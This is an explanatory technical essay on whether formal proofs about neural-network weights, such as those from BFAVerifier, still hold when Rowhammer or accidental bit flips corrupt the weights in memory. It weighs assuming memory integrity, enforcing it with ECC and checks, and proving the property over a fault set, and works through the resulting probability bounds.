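On an H200, the rotation increased storage by 0.1% to 0.6%, prompt-processing time by 5.2% to 14.1% and the time to generate a token by 0.5% to 9.8%. It protects only the 8-bit weights of the model's linear layers. The tests cover only attackers who can't alter the step sizes, word embeddings, normalization parameters or the rotation's own settings. An attack on step sizes, like the one on vision transformers described earlier, would therefore bypass the rotation.

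### Guarding only the parameters that a proof leaves open

Guarding a few parameters closely takes much less work than checking all of them at every read. BFAVerifier can identify which ones to guard, because it lists every parameter it could not prove safe. In the aircraft networks, the approximate analysis left an average of roughly 13 to 270 of about 13,300 parameters unproved. The owner could keep those in on-chip memory, or store three copies of each and use the value that at least two copies share.

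A list of harmful bits from an attack search is much less useful than a list from a sound verifier, because the search finds only some of them. A sound verifier shows that every parameter missing from its list is safe under the chosen fault model. In one experiment on VGG16, researchers ran ten rounds of search, treating the bits found in earlier rounds as protected, and the attack remained about as effective.

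The saving depends on assuming that only one parameter is altered. In the small network, guarding the two weights out of the second hidden unit stops every harmful single flip for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. It doesn't stop the pair of flips that progressive bit search missed, which alters both weights into the first hidden unit. Leaving either of those weights unguarded is safe only while the other is intact. A list of weights to guard that also covered pairs of flips would take far longer to compute and would probably be longer.

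Each list also applies to only one property and one region of inputs. An owner who wants to protect the answers to many different images has to guard every parameter on any of their lists, which could be a large share of the network. Zhang and colleagues suggest guarding the layers with the most unproved parameters first, but those layers differed between the aircraft networks and the digit classifiers. The owner should also guard the few step sizes, which BFAVerifier doesn't analyse.

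## Whether a proof about the stored model holds for the running one

A verifier's proof that the stored model satisfies a property also holds for the running model if the two are identical. Bit flips in the weights make them differ, so the proof no longer guarantees that the running model satisfies the property. Owners can address this in three ways: state that the proof assumes intact memory, enforce that assumption with hardware and checks, or prove the property for every network that the expected faults can produce.

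### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise concerns only the file, so a bit flip in the running model doesn't affect it. A sound verifier establishes this premise if the verifier has no bugs and interprets the file the same way as the program that runs the network.

The second premise is about one piece of hardware at one moment, so a proof about a file can't establish it. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) separate deductive statements, which follow from a formal model, from inductive ones, which rest on observation. Rowhammer is one of their examples. A successful attack on verified software leaves the proof correct, but it shows that the machine violates the proof's assumption that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it.

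If the second premise is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, 30 of the 32 single flips in the small network leave its property intact. Even if that premise is true, the network can give a wrong answer, because faults can also hit the program or the values passing between layers. *JITterFlip* (2026), for instance, describes an attack that uses a one-bit fault in the software that runs a language model.

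### Assuming intact memory, and saying so

The first repair is to state the hidden assumption explicitly, which requires no change to the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example. It lists the assumptions behind a machine-checked proof about an operating-system kernel, including that the hardware works correctly, has not been tampered with and runs within its operating conditions. According to the page, the proof's predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray changes memory.

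An evaluator can use such a list of assumptions to decide where to look. Murray and van Oorschot cite the view that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on its assumptions. But many readers never read the list. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explained that the proofs don't guarantee this.

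### Enforcing integrity

The second repair uses ECC and checksums as evidence that the running weights match the stored ones, instead of assuming that they do. The conclusion then holds as of the last check. Applying it to a later inference still requires assuming that the weights did not change in between.

This evidence depends on how the machine is configured. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that GPUs with GDDR6 memory leave ECC off by default. OSG therefore asks administrators to verify that ECC is on and that the IOMMU is actively isolating devices. ECC may not be enough even when it is on. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) mounted Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC memory, and GPUThor later did the same on a graphics card.

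Another way to enforce integrity is to keep the attacker's rows away from the weights. Berger and Naseredini, in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, model a simple programming language in which every read or write may flip bits in nearby rows. They prove that a program behaves exactly as it would without Rowhammer if flips never reach beyond a fixed number of rows, protected rows lie at least that far apart, and the program touches only protected rows. The result holds for any flip probabilities, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

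Whether the theorem applies to the running model depends on how the memory is laid out. An owner has to know which rows are physically close, and on a GPU that isn't obvious. Hu and colleagues found that the rows that disturbed a given victim row were one to seven places away in address order. The layout also takes extra memory. If flips can reach two rows away, protected rows must be three apart, so a model with 8 GB of weights would take up 24 GB.

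### Proving the property for a whole set of networks

The third repair weakens the second premise so that it is easier to satisfy. Let F be a fault model that includes the stored model itself. The argument becomes:

1. Every network in F satisfies the property.
2. The running model is in F.
3. So the running model satisfies the property.

BFAVerifier does this for flips in one parameter. An older precedent from program verification, *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (2018), describes a graph algorithm that keeps one array in memory exposed to Rowhammer and every other variable in memory that the analysis assumes is reliable. So even there, the third repair relied on one of the other repairs for most of the data.

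The new second premise can still fail, but for accidental faults its failure has a probability. If the running model is in F, it satisfies the property. A running model that violates the property must therefore be outside F, which gives

P(faults make the running model violate the property) ≤ P(faults put the running model outside F)

The inequality holds however the faults arise. The chance of a wrong answer from altered weights is even smaller, because an input must also expose the violation. An ordinary proof is the special case in which F contains only the stored model, so the right-hand side is the chance of any flip.

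### Working the bound

The earlier figure of 0.2% for the smallest digit classifier is an example of this bound. Its 66,240 bits each flip independently between loading and inference, with an illustrative probability of one in a million. The expected number of flips, λ, is then 0.066, and the chance of two or more is close to

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) ≈ 0.0021

A proof that covers only the intact network no longer applies if any bit flips, which has a 6.4% chance of happening. Extending the proof to cover every single flip reduces the chance that it won't apply to 0.2%, the chance of two or more flips.

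The table repeats the calculation for larger networks. The last column does not assume that flips are independent. It uses Markov's inequality, by which the chance of two or more flips is at most half the expected number of flips.

| Network | Bits | Chance of a flip per bit | Any flip | Two or more, if independent | Two or more, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 3 layers of 10 units | 66,240 | 1 in 10^6 | 6.4% | 0.21% | 3.3% |
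| Digit classifier, 3 layers of 50 units | 378,880 | 1 in 10^6 | 31.5% | 5.6% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion 8-bit weights | 64 billion | 1 in 10^6 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 8 billion 8-bit weights | 64 billion | 1 in 10^12 | 6.2% | 0.20% | 3.2% |

A modest-sized language model therefore needs memory about a million times more reliable than the small classifier's to get the same 0.2% from a single-flip proof. Nobody has such a proof for a model of that size.

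The 0.2% in the first row relies on a proof that doesn't exist for any of the 20 images in the reported test, because BFAVerifier found a harmful single flip in that row's classifier for each one. The proof does exist for the classifier in the second row, where the bound is 5.6%.

A partial proof can be useful because F may exclude flips that nobody has proved safe. If 1% of the small classifier's parameters had not been proved safe, the chance of a single flip in one of them would add about 0.06 percentage points, for a total near 0.27%. The four step sizes, which the proof doesn't cover, have 128 bits in total and add another 0.01 percentage points. Against accidental flips, proving 99% of the parameters safe therefore gives most of the benefit of proving them all safe.

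The longer the weights stay in memory, the more likely a flip becomes, so reloading them helps. If flips arrive at a steady rate, reloading twice as often halves λ, the expected number of flips between reloads, and cuts the chance of two flips in that period to roughly a quarter. Because there are twice as many periods, the total risk of two flips between reloads roughly halves over a day or a year.

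The weakest assumption in the calculation is that flips are independent. In tests on several real memory modules, *HammerSim* (2026) found that some regions were much more vulnerable to Rowhammer flips than others. If flips in the small classifier always came in pairs but their average number stayed the same, the chance of two or more would be 3.3%, almost sixteen times the figure for independent flips. An owner who also relies on ECC should choose F to include clusters of flips, since those are the faults that get past ECC.

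### Why the figure fails against an attacker

The 0.2% is how often two bits flip by chance. An attacker who can flip two suitable bits does it on purpose, and can pick the most damaging of about 2.2 billion pairs. The inequality still holds, but its right-hand side may be close to 1.

Attackers also choose how many times to try. If an attacker can't aim and each independent attempt has a 0.21% chance of leaving F, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 88%.

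A guarantee against an attacker must therefore assume a limit on what the attacker can do, rather than a probability. BFAVerifier's default limit is one altered parameter. Zhang and colleagues exclude attackers who can manipulate memory directly. They write that tools such as DeepHammer can typically cause only a single bit flip, but DeepHammer's published attacks used 2 to 24 flips.

### Has anyone been attacked this way?

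Sceptics can point out that these attacks need a program on the victim's machine, detailed knowledge of its memory and usually a lot of luck, and that criminals have easier options. In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 48 experiments from 32 papers and knew of no Rowhammer attack outside academia. They criticize the field for small samples, overestimated attackers and unrealistic scenarios. *ρHammer* (2025), which presents a new attack, acknowledges that such attacks are getting harder. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that Google paid $600 for the discovery of the GPUBreach attack but can pay $43,000 for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser, and infers that Google doesn't rate the danger very highly.

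GPUHammer's flips came from a single card, but Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found nearly all of their A6000 cards vulnerable with ECC off. The Next Web notes that an unshared GPU is also exposed if it runs untrusted code, such as a downloaded model, a software package or an AI agent in a sandbox. Taking over a machine took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and now takes 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

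Sims wrote in 2026 that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack in the wild. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that these attacks are rare than it would be for most attacks, because flipping a bit of a weight in memory doesn't change the stored file. But it is some evidence, and an owner with unpatched software and weak passwords should fix those before defending against Rowhammer.

The objection is less persuasive to someone who wants a proof, because people use formal verification when never having seen a failure isn't enough assurance for them. If the second premise rests on nobody having seen it fail, the conclusion has no better support than that premise does.

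Particle strikes and defective chips cause errors even on private machines, and *HammerSim* cites evidence that ordinary programs under normal load have accidentally triggered Rowhammer flips. An attacker who has physical access to a camera or sensor doesn't need shared hardware, because a coil or laser can reach the device's memory directly.

### Why attack the weights if root access is available?

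An attacker who takes over the host by flipping bits in a page table, as in GDDRHammer, can replace the weights, rewrite the program or change the network's answers after it produces them. A proof about the weights doesn't help against this attacker, because it would have to cover every possible network, and no useful property holds for all of them.

That much is correct, and protecting the host doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can overwrite the weights. The second repair has to fix this, using isolation and integrity checks that run somewhere the attacker can't reach.

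The objection doesn't apply to accidental bit flips, which can occur anywhere in memory. Hu and colleagues assume memory pages of 2 MB. If each page needs an 8-byte page-table entry, a model has about 260,000 weight bits for every bit in those entries, so a random flip is far more likely to land in a weight. The objection also doesn't apply to many embedded devices. The Cortex-M3 microcontroller in the laser experiments has no page tables to attack, and an attacker using a laser already has physical access to the device.

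The third repair therefore makes the most sense for a small network on a device where faults are few and mostly accidental, and the least sense on a shared GPU that runs strangers' code.

### Is memory integrity the hardware's job?

Every proof about software assumes that some layer beneath the software works correctly. A verifier can't repair a memory chip, and proofs would be impractical if each tool had to model every fault in every layer below. *The RowHammer Problem and Other Issues We May Face* (2017) gives two rules for memory: a read should not change any data, and a write should change data only at its own address. If chips followed these rules, and something else handled particle strikes and tampering, verifiers could ignore bit flips. Wurm notes that the protections in use for stored weights are redundancy and error-correcting codes, not verification, which fits his result that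 exact verification is very hard when many weights can vary at once.

This is the most convincing of the three objections, and Berger and Naseredini's theorem shows how the work could be divided. The hardware side guarantees that flips stay within a certain distance, the system's designer places the data accordingly, and the verifier's proof then applies unchanged.

The proof holds for the running model only if someone ensures that the hardware meets the proof's assumptions. The same 2017 paper describes an ordinary program that broke both rules on three commercial systems. Cojocar, Kim and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* that cloud providers had no systematic way to test whether their own servers were vulnerable, and proposed one. ECC is off by default on many GPUs, and the person who could turn it on may not know that a proof relies on memory staying intact.

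Physical attacks can also corrupt the weights without violating the manufacturer's guarantee. The guarantee covers only a stated range of voltage, temperature and clock speed, and an attacker who holds the device can push it outside that range. Rare accidental errors don't violate the guarantee either, because manufacturers aim for low error rates, not zero.

A proof about a neural network may assume memory integrity, as seL4's proof does, but whoever deploys the network has to know about the assumption and have some reason to believe it.

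### What each repair leaves to trust

| Component | Assume integrity | Enforce integrity | Prove the property for all of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, and the memory of the machine that ran it | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Translation from the file to the running program | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Weights in memory | trusted | checked, but trusted between check and use | trusted only to stay within F |
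| Step sizes and other shared numbers | trusted | checked if the checksum includes them | trusted unless F includes them |
| Program code, activations and arithmetic | trusted | trusted unless a separate check covers them | trusted unless F includes them |
| ECC, IOMMU and memory layout | trusted where the machine relies on them | trusted, including their settings | needed only to justify the choice of F |
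| Checking program, its reference value and its memory | not used | trusted | not used |
| Fault rate, or limit on the attacker | not used | needed to judge how often to check | trusted |

The checking program also sits in memory, so bit flips can corrupt it too. A random flip in the reference hash almost always causes a false alarm, which is inconvenient but safe. A flip in the instruction that compares the computed hash with the reference could make every check pass. But there is much less to protect than in the model itself. A 256-bit hash is 250 million times smaller than 8 billion 8-bit weights, so an owner can keep it on a separate machine or in several copies.

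A fault in the verifier's own computer could also make it report a proof that doesn't exist. The seL4 project reduces this risk by using a proof assistant with a small trusted core, and a separate small program can recheck its proofs. BFAVerifier relies on a large commercial solver for its exact step, so its users have to trust more code. Running the analysis again on a different machine would guard against a random fault but not against a bug in the solver.

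### What an honest guarantee would contain

A claim that a proof holds for the running model should state which file the proof covers, which property it establishes and for which inputs. It should also give the fault model, including the number formats it covers, and list what it leaves out. For accidental faults, the claim should give the assumed fault rate, the period that rate applies to and whether the calculation treats flips as independent. For attacks, it should give the assumed limit on the attacker and the reason for it. If the guarantee depends on ECC, isolation or regular checks, the operator needs to know which settings to keep on and how often to run the checks.

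For the digit classifier with three hidden layers of 50 units, such a statement could read:

For the model file with this hash and these 20 images, BFAVerifier proved that flipping any single bit in the 47,360 stored weights and biases leaves the predicted digit unchanged. The proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact. It does not cover other images, two or more flips (whether random or caused by an attacker), or faults in the step sizes, the program or the values passing between layers. If each weight or bias bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping between loading and inference, there is a 5.6% chance that two or more will flip. We have not measured the actual flip rate on this device.
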